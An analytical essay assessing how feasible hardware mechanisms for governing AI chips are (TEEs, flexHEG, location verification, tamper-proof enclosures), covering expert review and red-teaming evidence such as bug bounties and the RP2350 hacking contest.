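Reuel and colleagues list two open problems with TEEs on AI chips. One is whether they do enough. TEEs are common in central processors, but the most notable AI chip to have one was Nvidia's H100. It was unclear whether these TEEs could reliably attest to a particular chip's identity or to the data it was processing. Most implementations also didn't protect work spread across several AI chips, which is a serious gap because developers train the largest models on thousands of them.

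The other problem is security. Reuel and colleagues write that nobody yet knew how secure these systems were in practice, because of "a lack of independent testing". They note that independent tests of TEEs in central processors had found many potential vulnerabilities, and they call for research on the AI chips' TEEs and on the features underneath them, such as Nvidia's GPU system processor, a control unit on the chip.

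This is about as good as a short entry gets. It explains why nobody knew whether the TEEs were secure and what kind of work would answer the question, without claiming that they were insecure, which nobody had shown. The comparison with CPUs suggests that the first serious tests would probably find vulnerabilities. Outside researchers have since run tests of this kind.

But the catalogue doesn't repeat the warning everywhere it matters. Reuel and colleagues also discuss using TEEs to verify what a chip has computed, to show that the public is using the same model that auditors examined, and to let several parties share control of a model. In the entry on shared control, they write that evidence from the chip would let every party know what will happen to the data it uploads, but this holds only if the TEE is secure. The entry calls the approach hypothetical but doesn't mention the lack of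 testing. The entry on audits doesn't mention it either, although it covers several other difficulties, including the large amount of computation required. The entry on verifying computations does refer readers to the hardware security section.

The omissions matter because Reuel and colleagues designed the sections to be read selectively. Someone who read only the section on audits could finish it worried about computing costs but unaware of a more basic doubt.

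The catalogue also differs in emphasis from one of its own sources. Reuel and colleagues call accurately detecting a chip's location "an open challenge", while the IAPS paper they cite for one possible approach describes ping-based checks as feasible and relatively cheap. Aarne is an author of both works, though Reuel and colleagues warn that being an author doesn't imply agreement with every part of the catalogue. The two statements are compatible, because showing that a chip is outside China is easier than locating it. Still, a congressional aide could quote either one accurately and give a very different impression than by quoting the other.

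### FlexHEG as six problems

The flexHEG's unsolved problems come closer to a true list of necessary conditions, since it is a single design. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed it in *Interim Report* (August 2024). In February 2025 one co-author, David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, gave a talk on whether anyone could build it.

In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) starts with requirements, such as that the owner must be able to trust that the chip won't spy on them, and that the governing authority must be able to block forbidden computations even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. He then offers "some evidence" that this is feasible by breaking the problem into six smaller ones "which are still not all completely solved". He numbers only the first, but his description divides fairly naturally as follows.

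| Component | What it has to do | Dalrymple's comment on its status |
|---|---|---|
| Security perimeter | Sense every kind of break-in, including by heat, force or electricity | None |
| Noise generation | Mask information that leaks out as sound or electromagnetic signals | "Should be physically possible" |
| Self-disabling | Make the processor and its data unusable after tampering | "Can be done" with tiny fuses and keys derived from the chip's physical quirks |
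| Secure processor | Block any program that the rules don't permit | None, but he compares it to a separate unit on Intel's chips |
| Rule updates | Receive signed rules, perhaps every 10 minutes | None, but one-way broadcasts could deliver them |
| Encrypted connections | Let chips exchange data safely and check rules across a whole cluster | "A couple of ways to do that" |

The table shows that readers learn little from the phrase "not all completely solved." It would be true whether five of the six problems were solved and the sixth nearly so, or engineers had barely started on any of them.

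The comments also rest on different kinds of evidence, but none comes from testing the component itself. For noise generation, Dalrymple argues from physics that a designer should be able to list every way information could escape and mask each one, because any volume has a surface and signals weaken with distance. This is a decent argument that no law of nature forbids the design, but a weaker one that engineers will think of every escape route, which they must do because an attacker needs only one.

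Dalrymple's most useful statement about the status of these problems comes before the list. He is confident about software, citing HACMS, a US defence research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as showing that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs. He says that much development remains, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4, a small operating-system core, and verifying them mathematically. By contrast, he calls securing hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks "less clearly possible". This suggests that the perimeter, the noise and the self-disabling mechanism are the hard half of the list, although he doesn't label them that way in the list itself.

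The list of six problems may also be incomplete, because it has no separate entry for two problems that Dalrymple's proposal raises. One use he describes is requiring safety tests for any large computation that involves reinforcement learning or biological sequence data. The secure processor would run the tests, but somebody first has to invent tests that a determined developer can't fool. He also wants the authority to be able to rule out certain future policies irreversibly, which later flexHEG papers treat as probably out of reach for early versions.

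### What has happened since the talk

Technology similar to some of the components already exists. In April 2025, four security devices sold by IBM and Private Machines held the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although an older IBM model had been broken. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to release far more heat than these devices do, up to 1,200 watts from each Nvidia B200. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan offer a starting point for the secure processor, and Nvidia's H100 can encrypt some of its traffic, though this adds delay. An early flexHEG prototype relied on detailed power measurements.

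That spring, flexHEG's designers estimated that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that designing an open rule-checking processor would take 10 to 40. The estimates are useful, but the designers had in mind a much weaker enclosure than the one in Dalrymple's talk, which must respond to an attack by making the chip useless.

A year later, flexHEG was still in Ansari's "requires R&D" tier. That rating covers the whole design, so it doesn't show how many of Dalrymple's six problems, if any, engineers have solved since his talk. The public evidence from 2026 doesn't seem to settle that either, so it would be wrong to describe any of them as solved for a working flexHEG.

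### When every part has to work

People tend to be too optimistic about plans with several necessary parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mechanism depends on six problems, each with an 80% chance of being solved in time, and that success on one has no bearing on the others. The chance of solving all six is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

So a mechanism that depends on solving all six problems has about a 26% chance of being ready, even though each problem is likely to be solved. The most likely single outcome, at 39%, is that engineers solve exactly five of the six, leaving a project that looks nearly finished but doesn't work. For an 80% chance overall, each problem would need a more than 96% chance of being solved.

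If the list omits a seventh problem, also with an 80% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all falls to 21%. Completeness therefore matters a great deal, and it's hard to check. Reuel and colleagues tested an early version of their taxonomy with a focus group of five experts. They then consulted more than 30 researchers and practitioners, partly to find missing problems, and still call the catalogue incomplete.

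Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation, and dropping it can move the answer either way. Often the same factor helps solve several problems. If there is a 70% chance that Nvidia cooperates, and each problem has a 95% chance of being solved with its help and a 45% chance without it, each problem still has an 80% chance overall, since 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.8. The chance of solving all six becomes 0.7 × 0.95⁶ + 0.3 × 0.45⁶, or about 52%, twice the earlier figure. If the six were always solved or left unsolved together, it would be 80%.

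Solving one problem can also make another harder to solve. The teams may compete for the same few hardware security engineers, or a good solution to one problem may undermine the solution to another. Reuel and colleagues give an example that applies directly to flexHEG: AI chips need powerful cooling and very fast connections to other chips, and both have to cross the boundary of a tamper-proof enclosure. An enclosure with no openings would be easier to defend but would leave no way for the cables to get in. In the extreme case, where solving some of the problems always prevented solving another, the chance of solving all six would be zero even if each had an 80% chance of being solved.

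A problem is more likely to be solved if there is a backup plan. If two independent solutions each have a 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 84%. Dalrymple mentions two ways to check rules across a cluster, so that item may be more likely to be solved than it looks.

The 26% in the example above shows why a whole system may be unlikely to be ready even when each part seems doable. It is not a forecast for flexHEG, since Ansari gives no probabilities. He writes that four priority mechanisms, including flexHEG, would together "for the first time" provide the technical basis for verifiable international agreements. If an agreement needed all four, and each had an independent 80% chance of being ready, the chance of having all four would be 41%. If flexHEG's chance were only 26% and the others stayed at 80%, the combined chance would drop to 13%.

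### From the list to the summary

Reuel and colleagues' abstract makes no promise about hardware that the list could restrain. The two-page policy brief at the end of the paper is a better test, because many policymakers will read nothing else. The brief says that hardware mechanisms could help with private access to data and models, checks on the use of computing power, and proof of audit results. In the next sentence, it describes their use for these purposes as "largely unproven".

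The summary keeps the doubt beside the claim, which many policy papers don't do, but it leaves out the reason. "Unproven" might mean that the products are new, or that attackers have already broken them. The full entry is narrower and more useful, because it says that outsiders hadn't tested the security of TEEs on AI chips. An official who read that would have known to pay for outside testing.

None of the brief's four recommendations is conditional on an open problem being solved. Reuel and colleagues recommend funding for technical AI governance, close collaboration between policymakers and technical experts, research inside government bodies, and more attention at international summits. The recommendation on collaboration comes closest, because experts would help define feasible objectives. But a government could follow all four and still pass a law that relied on untested trusted execution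 environments (TEEs).

The paper avoids taking a position on whether governance proposals are desirable or effective, and advice about when to adopt one might have broken that rule. The brief could still have included conditional advice, for instance that any government planning to rely on TEEs against hostile owners should first have an independent team attack them with physical access to the chip. Because the catalogue and the brief belong to the same paper, nobody can tell whether the brief's claims would have been stronger without the catalogue.

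Dalrymple's talk put the feasibility claim and the caveat in the same sentence, but its web page is much less careful. The page, on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, opens with a summary that stresses the importance of mechanisms that can adapt and scale "while maintaining strong protection against electromagnetic, physical, and cyber attacks". Those are requirements, but a hurried reader could easily take them for achievements. An earlier summary, which introduces Dalrymple by his nickname, Davidad, highlights the framework's "robust defense against various attacks". The later wording is slightly more cautious, but there is no sign that the list of problems prompted the change. Neither summary mentions that any of the six problems is unsolved, or that Dalrymple is less sure about physical and electromagnetic attacks. He may not have written either summary, so speakers have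 good reason to check how their talks are described.

FlexHEG's designers went on to make policy recommendations in 2025, some of which deliberately came before the technical problems were solved. They suggested that governments could create demand for the technology by requiring tamper-response features under export rules, while noting that no standard existed for tamper protection suited to AI chips. That can be sensible industrial policy, since manufacturers may not build a feature until somebody requires it. But meeting the requirement would depend on solving an open problem, and legislators ought to know that when they vote. Ansari's advice not to pass laws as if immature mechanisms already existed is the clearest case of a recommendation that waits for solutions, though it follows more from the readiness tiers than from any list of problems.

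### Can a list make a proposal look easier than it is?

A list of six unsolved problems on a slide looks like a work plan. Each item resembles something familiar to engineers, such as a fuse, a sensor or an encrypted cable, and the reader may also give the speaker credit for candour. Dalrymple presents the division into smaller problems as evidence of feasibility, but any problem can be divided, even an impossible one. A perpetual motion machine consists of a wheel, a bearing and a source of free energy, and the last of these cannot exist.

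Lists can also change how people talk about a proposal by presenting doubts as research projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) invited proposals for research that "demonstrates the feasibility" of flexHEG and advances its technical maturity. It encouraged applicants to read at least the *Memo* (2024), a short case for the idea, and ideally the full interim report. Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute funded the round, according to the fund's page, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024).

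By calling for a demonstration, the funders acknowledged that feasibility was still in question, since they wouldn't pay for one they thought already existed. But they asked for a demonstration rather than a finding either way. A team that could prove one of the components impossible might reasonably have wondered whether to apply, even though its result would perhaps have been the most valuable of the round. Most funding for new technology works this way, so a problem list used as a funding agenda will tend to attract people who expect the technology to be feasible.

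The best reply to all this is that a vague proposal is even harder to criticise. If somebody says only that secure AI chips are feasible, a sceptic can do little except disagree. A list gives reviewers, such as the hardware security experts who met at a workshop in August 2024, specific claims to attack. It also makes it easier to notice if a problem is never mentioned again, since anyone can ask in 2027 what became of the noise generator.

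That reply seems right to me only for lists whose items could fail. The catalogue's heading "Ensuring the robustness of anti-tamper approaches" names a direction for research, which no experiment could show to be wrong. Dalrymple's items are better here, even though he gives them no proper status. An engineer could refute flexHEG as he defines it by showing that cooling and cables can't cross the perimeter without leaving a way in, and wouldn't need to judge the other parts.

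## What changes when hardware security experts review a proposal?

Engineers can refute a list of unsolved problems only if they read it. Policy researchers write many of the proposals for governing AI chips, but hardware security experts are the ones who specialize in how such devices fail. How much their review improves a feasibility claim depends on who chose the experts, what they could see, whether anyone published their objections, and whether the authors then revised the text.

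### What institutes require before they publish

RAND, a large US policy research institute, published one of the early proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, first issued in 1997 and last revised in 2022, has six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. RAND applies them at the start of a project, during the work, and when it reviews the finished product. Researchers must keep up with the theories and methods of their field to meet the standard for rigor. A project should also draw on varied perspectives, including those of its reviewers, to meet the standard for inclusion.

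RAND's published standards set no minimum number of reviewers and don't require any of them to know the subject. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes the institute's quality assurance as "robust and exacting" but gives no detail about reviewers. RAND may well be stricter in practice, but a paper on chip licensing could meet the published standards without a chip engineer reading it.

CNAS doesn't seem to publish a review rule, but its acknowledgements give some idea of how it reviews papers. In a report on global computing power, the CNAS author thanks 11 people for feedback on drafts. Two of them, Lennart Heim and Erich Grunewald, also gave feedback on CNAS's December 2024 paper on chip security and on Brass and Aarne's paper on location checks. They know the field well, which is presumably why authors keep asking them. But if the same few people review every paper, they will probably miss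 the same things each time.

Some organisations outside AI policy have firmer rules. The National Academies require a diverse group of experts other than the authors to review every product before release. The authors must consider all the comments and submit a revised draft, which one or two impartial outside experts then judge. RTI Press is the publishing arm of a US research institute. Its *Information and Instructions for Reviewers* requires at least two expert reviews, from inside and outside the institute, but only one for research and policy briefs. That seems the wrong way round, since a busy official is more likely to read the brief.

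Unwritten review rules are common elsewhere too. On Think Tanks, an organisation that studies policy institutes, describes ten think tanks in Eastern Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States. Nine had a peer-review policy, but only four had put it in writing. When a reviewer and an author disagreed, they usually settled it between themselves. A reviewer who thinks a chip won't survive an attack may therefore have to persuade the author who claimed it would.

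Even under a strict rule, somebody has to decide which kind of expert a paper needs. A proposal to tie export licences to chip features, such as a built-in meter, could go to a trade lawyer, an economist and a specialist on China. All three would be experts, but they might all miss that the chip's owner could reset the meter.

Readers can't learn much about review from the label "working paper" either. RAND's *Working Paper Briefs* describes the briefs as summaries of "reviewed working papers", so at RAND the label has sometimes been compatible with review, though many readers take it to mean that a paper is unfinished or hasn't been formally reviewed. When CNAS (2024) announced its December paper, it used "A Working Paper" as the subtitle and then called the document a report. The word "primer" appears in its web address. A sentence on who had reviewed the paper, and for what, would have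 been more useful than any of these names.

### A workshop whose findings took 14 months to appear

In April 2024, RAND held a workshop where 13 experts considered four hardware-enabled mechanisms, and it published the results in June 2025. A workshop gets technical criticism more directly than circulating a draft does, because participants can question one another and an engineer can reject an idea before anyone has written a paper about it.

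During those 14 months, FlexHEG's designers released their interim report, CNAS released its paper on the chip supply chain, and members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. None of them could cite the published findings. Participants may have privately shared what they learned, but that would have helped only people who knew whom to ask.

Chips were also changing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that AI data centres may upgrade to a new generation of chips about every two years, so 14 months is more than half a generation. Some of what the experts said about physical attacks will have remained true, but an assessment of what current chips can do is soon outdated. A two-page note of the main objections, published within a month, would probably have helped people writing proposals at the time more than a full report the following year.

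### When the reviewers sign the paper

O'Gara and colleagues went further and made hardware security experts their co-authors. Their paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Six of the ten authors are hardware security academics, at universities in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands. The paper covers four mechanisms: verified reports of what chips have computed, checks on how many chips are connected, location checks and operating licences. For each one, it describes how the mechanism might work, how somebody might attack it and what researchers still need to find out. It lists 24 open questions, eight of them about location checks.

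Much of the detail that these experts add concerns whether governance could rely on an existing feature. For example, AI chips already count many of their own operations, but a regulator needs a meter that the user can't reset. Manufacturers built the existing counters to help programmers find faults and improve performance, so the user can control and reset them.

The meter also has to keep its total when the power goes off. Flash memory can do this, but writing to it is slow and constant rewriting wears it out, so a chip can't use it to record every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at intervals, perhaps once an hour, and adding a capacitor that stores just enough charge for the memory to save the latest value if the power fails. This is a modest engineering problem, but readers wouldn't learn of it from a policy paper that says chips "already track" their computation.

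The paper is also more exact about tampering. It calls hardware tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of an attack beyond some attackers' budgets but not all, and tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker could afford to succeed. By that definition, the same chip could be tamper-proof against a company but only tamper-resistant against a state. The paper adds that some attacks are getting easier because the microscopes and ion beams used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper. A claim that a chip is tamper-proof can therefore become false over time.

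Much of the existing research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. An enclosure for an AI chip has to cope with far more heat, and it also has to avoid false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enclosure wrongly detects a break-in once every 20 years. One chip's owner might never notice. In a cluster of 10,000 chips there would be:

10,000 ÷ 20 = 500 false alarms a year

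At more than one false alarm a day, the cluster would lose $15 million of hardware a year if each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, even without an attack. O'Gara and colleagues discuss responses that range from deleting a key to physically destroying the chip, so the tolerable rate of false alarms depends heavily on which response the designer picks.

Their treatment of cluster limits shows how ordinary data centre operations can complicate a proposal. In one version, the manufacturer assigns chips to a fixed set. The chips exchange data quickly within the set but only slowly with anything outside it, which makes it hard to join several sets for a large training run. But chips in big clusters fail often enough that operators have to replace them, so the set needs a secure way to add replacements. And if developers get better at training models across distant sites with slow connections, the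 limit will restrict them less.

O'Gara and colleagues also question whether governance needs trusted execution environments (TEEs) as much as CNAS suggested in January 2024, when it based verification on them. A small cryptographic module, combined with a secure meter, might be enough for some purposes. Such a module does only a few jobs, such as signing messages and checking signatures, so it has fewer potential flaws, and engineers have a better chance of proving mathematically that it works. A TEE can run any program, which makes it more useful but harder to secure. Most of these mechanisms are probably also easier to secure, but less useful, when they do fewer jobs.

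Co-authorship has a drawback, though. A co-author has to agree on wording with the people who proposed an idea, while an outside reviewer can tell them to drop it. Gabriel Kulp and James Petrie, two of the ten authors, had each worked on earlier proposals for operating licences. The paper's discussion of attacks on licences starts with counterfeit, reused and shared licences, and gives a neat fix for each from Petrie's earlier work. It then covers tampering with the meter, or with the part that slows the chip down, but gives no specific fix. The tampering attacks look like the harder problems, and a hostile reviewer would probably have put them first.

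The academics may also have an interest, since people who study hardware security benefit when a paper calls for more research on it. The 24 questions are still real, but this interest may help explain why the paper doesn't rate the four mechanisms or estimate how long any of them would take. A legislator who reads it will learn a good deal about what could go wrong with each mechanism, but not which to expect first.

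O'Gara and colleagues state the limits prominently, writing in the abstract that they identify open questions and that robust, scalable solutions need further research. They also presented this version to other researchers in a ten-minute talk at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. But no earlier version was written without the academics, so nobody can say how much of the caution came from the academics.

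### Seven professors who did not write the memo

The memo *Location Verification for AI Chips* used experts as interviewees. It builds on Brass and Aarne's paper of the same title. The memo names no author and has no date, but it cites a CNAS paper of 11 December 2024, so it must have been finished after that. It opens by naming seven professors whose interviews informed it, then states that they did not write it and that readers shouldn't take it as their view. The executive summary, which comes next, calls the system "practical, implementable".

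The disclaimer is honest, and many authors who consult experts leave one out. But readers still learn about the seven professors before they reach the claim, and will probably trust it more as a result. The memo doesn't attribute any point to a particular professor or report whether any of them objected.

Four of the seven (Ari Juels, AbdelRahman Abdou, Katharina Kohls and Zachary Weinberg) co-wrote research that the memo cites. They were good people to ask because researchers usually know the limits of their own methods better than anyone. It would still have been useful to interview someone whose job was defeating those methods.

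The memo does include the practical detail that most AI chips can't carry out a location check alone, because they are specialised and rely on an ordinary processor in the same server to communicate with the internet. That processor would have to relay messages between the chip and the landmark servers without being able to copy the chip's credentials or answer on its behalf.

The claims about accuracy need more care. The executive summary cites research by Kohls and a co-author that achieved a median error under 100 km, which means up to half of the errors could have been larger. The memo later describes this as accuracy "within a 100km radius", which sounds like a maximum error. The difference matters for a chip near a restricted country's border, though hardly for one in the middle of Australia. The European result used 80 landmarks, and the memo cites similar precision in the United States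 with 450. Brass and Aarne had budgeted for a few dozen at most, though for the easier job of showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country.

The method for turning delays into distances has a subtler weakness. Landmarks would measure the delays between one another and use them to calculate a curve showing the greatest likely distance for each delay. About 95% of the measurements would fall below the curve. The other 5% would come from connections fast enough to cover more distance than the curve allows, so a chip on one of them would look closer to the landmark than it was.

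The memo's remedy for misleading results is to repeat the test over hours or days. That works for congestion, which comes and goes, but not for an unusually fast line, which stays fast. A smuggler who could rent such a line would have a lasting advantage, so it matters whether the limit comes from typical internet traffic or from the speed of light.

The memo is also inconsistent about the attacker. It says that adversaries may include states with significant resources, then plays down attacks through private cables or satellite links partly because they would require "significant resources". The security section has three sentences on physical tampering. They mention secure hardware features and future improvements, but not the possibility that an owner could extract the chip's key and use it elsewhere.

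O'Gara and colleagues discuss the same mechanism, and the two texts are easy to compare.

| Issue | O'Gara and colleagues | The memo |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Open question, especially near restricted countries | Sufficient to catch smuggling, but needs testing in permitted countries |
| Millions of chips | Open question | "Scalable" |
| The chip's key | Owners must be unable to read it; how to ensure this is an open question | Kept in a secure module on the chip |
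| Private high-speed links | A concern; many landmarks and repeated measurements would help | Possible in theory, but costly and likely to attract notice |
| False alarms | Open question | Repeat the test and look for a pattern |
| Data centres cut off from the internet | Open question | Owners must allow contact with the landmarks |

The memo has an answer in every row. Some of the answers are reasonable, and "open question" can be a way of avoiding a judgement. But O'Gara and colleagues explain the chip's key better. They say plainly that the whole method depends on keys that owners can't read, and skill in measuring internet delays can't provide such keys.

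The form of review can't explain all of these differences. O'Gara and colleagues were writing a research agenda, while the memo argues that a system could go ahead, so the two had reason to differ in tone. The choice of experts probably mattered too. The research that the memo cites from its interviewees is about location and timing on networks, which would explain why the memo covers timing in detail and chips only thinly.

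### Would anyone try this hard to break into an iPhone?

Chris Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, published an unsolicited critique of the first RAND and CNAS proposals in April 2024. He recommended reading both, and objected mostly that a secure system would probably be difficult, slow and expensive to design. Protection built into the chip is harder to attack, but it takes up space that could hold more computing cores. Software is cheaper and easier to change, but a state could extract it from the chip and search it for mistakes, or steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it.

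CNAS had cited Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside the iPhone, as an example of similar technology with a good record. Rohlf agreed that it had largely held up, but his best-known point is that the comparison understated the attacker's incentive. An adversary would spend far more to break an export control than to break into an iPhone, because the consequences would be far greater.

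This is a good argument, because a security record shows only how a device fared against the people who attacked it. But the incentive to attack an iPhone isn't small, since intelligence agencies and criminals also want to get into phones, and one flaw may work on millions of them.

The iPhone comparison fails more clearly on who the attacker is. When the phone stops its owner from installing an unauthorised app, the owner may want to defeat the restriction but has little to gain. When it protects the owner's messages from a foreign government, the attacker may have a large budget, but the owner wants the protection to work. An export control has to resist an owner who wants it to fail and may have a state's budget, and neither use of the iPhone tests that combination.

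Rohlf's most useful contribution may be his point about how the cost of an attack grows. The total cost is roughly:

total cost = cost of finding a method + (cost per chip × number of chips attacked)

Suppose, using invented figures, that somebody has smuggled 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, and that finding a way around their protection costs $10 million. If the method is a software flaw that works on every chip at no further cost, the attack adds only $1,000 per chip. If each chip also has a unique key that costs another $20,000 to extract, the total rises to $210 million, or $21,000 per chip. The protection can still be broken, but doing so takes away most of the profit.

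Rohlf therefore says that a mechanism should force the attacker to pay again for every chip. O'Gara and colleagues identify a case where even that may not be enough. If a rule limits how many chips can work together, an attacker may need to compromise only the few devices that link groups of chips, which they point out could cost much less than compromising every device. With 50 such devices among the 10,000 chips, the total falls to $10 million + (50 × $20,000) = $11 million, or $1,100 per chip. So the same tamper protection could be adequate for enforcing a licence that every chip checks for itself, but nearly useless for enforcing a limit on cluster size.

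Rohlf goes too far when he writes that there is no protection at all unless every export-controlled chip has the mechanism. A buyer who can't get the newest chips may have to use more of the older ones and pay more for power and cooling, which is still a burden. But Rohlf is right that attackers will look for the easiest route to computing power.

CNAS kept using the iPhone comparison after Rohlf criticized it. In December 2024 it still called the Secure Enclave "a highly reliable HEM", and in November 2025 the web summary of its January 2024 report still used the iPhone to show that the technology was in wide use. Both statements may be true of iPhones. CNAS had also warned from the start that existing technology needed hardening before anyone relied on it against adversaries, so Rohlf's criticism was not entirely new to it. But there is no sign that his point about the incentive to attack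 changed how CNAS used the example.

### Who chose the experts, and what could they see?

The three texts differ in how far a reader can check what the experts contributed.

| | O'Gara and colleagues | The memo | Rohlf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the experts | The workshop's organisers | The memo's author | Nobody; he volunteered |
| What they worked from | The full paper, as its authors | Not stated | The published proposals |
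| Objections in print | Merged into a joint text | None attributed to anyone | Published in full |
| Change in the claims | No earlier version to compare | No earlier version to compare | None on the iPhone comparison |

Rohlf's is the only case with a clear before and after, and it is also the one where the experts had the least influence over the authors. When an invited reviewer gets a draft changed, the public never sees the earlier version. An uninvited critic's objections are on the public record, but nobody has to revise in response. The National Academies' arbiters are meant to check that authors have dealt with reviewers' comments. Publishing the main objections beside the authors' replies would also let the public see what reviewers challenged, and would cost an institute very little.

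None of the three texts reports that the experts examined a manufacturer's confidential designs. O'Gara and colleagues say that testing existing protections on AI chips may be difficult without the designers' cooperation, and suggest starting with reprogrammable chips. Outside experts can say from general knowledge that a type of design tends to fail in a certain way, but to say whether Nvidia's current chip does, they would need to see the design or attack the chip.

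### The Clipper chip and the part nobody reviewed

Even experts with access to secrets can miss a problem that lies outside their assignment. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls while letting government agencies listen in with legal authority. The cipher was secret, so in 1993 the government let a panel of outside cryptographers study it, and they found no significant weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in a different part of the system, which was meant to preserve the government's access.

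The panel was right about the cipher, but anyone who heard that independent experts had approved "the Clipper chip" would have thought the panel had found much more than it did. The chip never came into wide use. O'Gara and colleagues attribute this to several concerns, including privacy and weaknesses in the technology, and use the case to argue for limits on what governments could do with AI chips.

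The precedent matters for feasibility claims mainly because a reviewer may examine only part of a system. Someone can review the timing of a location check while assuming that the chip's key is secure, or review the key while assuming that the landmark servers are honest. O'Gara and colleagues warn that components which are secure on their own may fail where they connect, so favourable reviews of each part wouldn't show that the whole system was secure. Authors who name their reviewers should also say which parts each one examined and which parts nobody examined. One extra line at the top of the location memo could have stated whether any of the seven professors had assessed how well the chip protects its key.

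## Has anyone tried to break the proposals?

A reviewer can say that a protection looks weak, but only an attack shows whether it can be broken and what resources that takes. Few public attacks seem to have targeted hardware made for AI governance. The best-documented ones targeted ordinary commercial chips.

### Three meanings of red-teaming

People use "red-teaming" for three activities that produce quite different evidence.

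| What the red team attacks | What this can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Working hardware | Whether particular people, with a known budget and access, can defeat a particular version | Whether better-funded people could, or whether the next version will hold |
| A design on paper | That a part is missing, two requirements conflict or the sums don't work | Flaws that appear only once somebody builds it |
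| The policy argument | Whether the mechanism would achieve its purpose if it worked perfectly | Whether it works |

A proposal to check the location of exported chips could be challenged in several ways. A hardware team could try to make a chip report a false location. Someone reviewing the design on paper might notice that it doesn't specify where the chip stores its key. A critic of the policy argument could grant that the check is unbreakable and ask about chips sold before it existed. A proposal can survive one of these challenges and fail another, so a legislator who hears "we red-teamed it" should ask what the team attacked.

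### The prize that CNAS asked for

In January 2024, CNAS recommended that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, set up red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) for working hardware. As a first step, it suggested a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of AI chips already on sale. The results would have helped officials decide when chips were secure enough for each stage of CNAS's proposed export licensing.

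When CNAS (2024) announced the report, it listed an AI chip red-teaming programme among its six recommendations. But no US agency seems to have publicly launched the programme, the bounties or the prize by late 2026. A classified or little-advertised effort could exist, and manufacturers may test their own chips without publishing the results, but neither would help a legislator or a foreign government judge a feasibility claim.

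Lack of precedent can't explain the gap, because DARPA, the US defence research agency, had already run a hardware bug bounty. Over 500 researchers competed for tens of thousands of dollars to find flaws in four secure processor designs. None of them broke the University of Michigan's entry, according to RISC-V International's *University of Michigan’s MORPHEUS technology emerges unscathed from bug bounty effort* (2021). The article also says the "unhackable" chip had lived up to its name, but one contest can't establish that a chip is unhackable.

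A readiness estimate should also include the time that testing takes. Scher and Thiergart expect a further delay of at least two years if location checks turn out to need chips with better security. That delay covers "extensive testing" and convincing each side that nobody has planted a backdoor.

### Prototypes and their testers

Petrie and Aarne's $10 million to $100 million development roadmap for FlexHEG calls for red-teaming the enclosure, the rule-checking processor, the software that applies the rules and the finished system. Their wording is weakest for the hardware: red teams should "ideally" test the enclosure, and test the processor "if possible". Hardware testing seems the wrong requirement to relax, since they concede that states can likely defeat the best enclosures available today. They add that the cost of doing so per device is difficult to estimate. A red team could measure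 that cost, which largely determines whether a smuggler would try.

Nobody seems to have published an account of trying to fool the early flexHEG prototype. The evidence on enclosures is also thin. Petrie and Aarne describe an experimental enclosure that senses intrusions by radio, and note that it had so far been tested with only one type of probe. They also cite research suggesting that people can defeat some of the seals used in Cold War arms control. They argue that doing this to a large share of the chips in a data centre would be hard to hide. This is plausible, but it depends on inspectors noticing the tampering, and nobody seems to have tested that in a data centre.

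Security specialists have at least begun to discuss the problem. A talk listed by the security conference Security BSides Las Vegas (2025) mentioned flexHEG and warned that existing protections are limited against an adversary with unlimited time with the hardware.

Tee and Happel tested their own fingerprinting method for location checks. Their accuracy figure measures how well the method recognises the right chip, not how well it resists a smuggler trying to make one chip pass for another. A useful next step would be to give an outside team several chips, a few months and a cash reward for a successful imitation.

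### An open contest on a cheap chip

Petrie and Aarne cite one test that others could copy, although they use it mainly to explain why flexHEG's processor needs protection against physical attack. In August 2024 the British computer company Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a small processor for electronic devices. According to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip*, two well-known hardware testers, Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn, had examined the chip before the launch. The company then offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret stored on it.

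Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) sets out rules that covered most of what a reader would need to interpret the result. They named the exact chip revision and defined success as running unauthorised code and using it to read the secret. Three judges would assess the entries, and an independent judge among them had the deciding vote. The company promised to publish winning entries, with some allowance for anonymity. It barred its own staff and their families, as well as residents of several sanctioned countries, including Russia and Iran.

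Nobody won in the first month, and Raspberry Pi extended the deadline to the end of December and doubled the prize. During the extension, Raspberry Pi's *30000 badges and still no hack* correctly reported that the security was "still unbroken", but in January 2025 the company announced four valid entries and paid each the full $20,000. It had also hired Roth and colleagues at the security firm Hextree to evaluate the chip, and they found a fifth weakness outside the contest. All four winning entries required physical access, which the owner of an AI chip has.

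In *Security through transparency*, Raspberry Pi wrote that the contest had led it to lower its estimates of how well one of its defences worked and of how difficult and costly certain attacks were. The winners and Roth later published a joint paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes protections against all five attacks.

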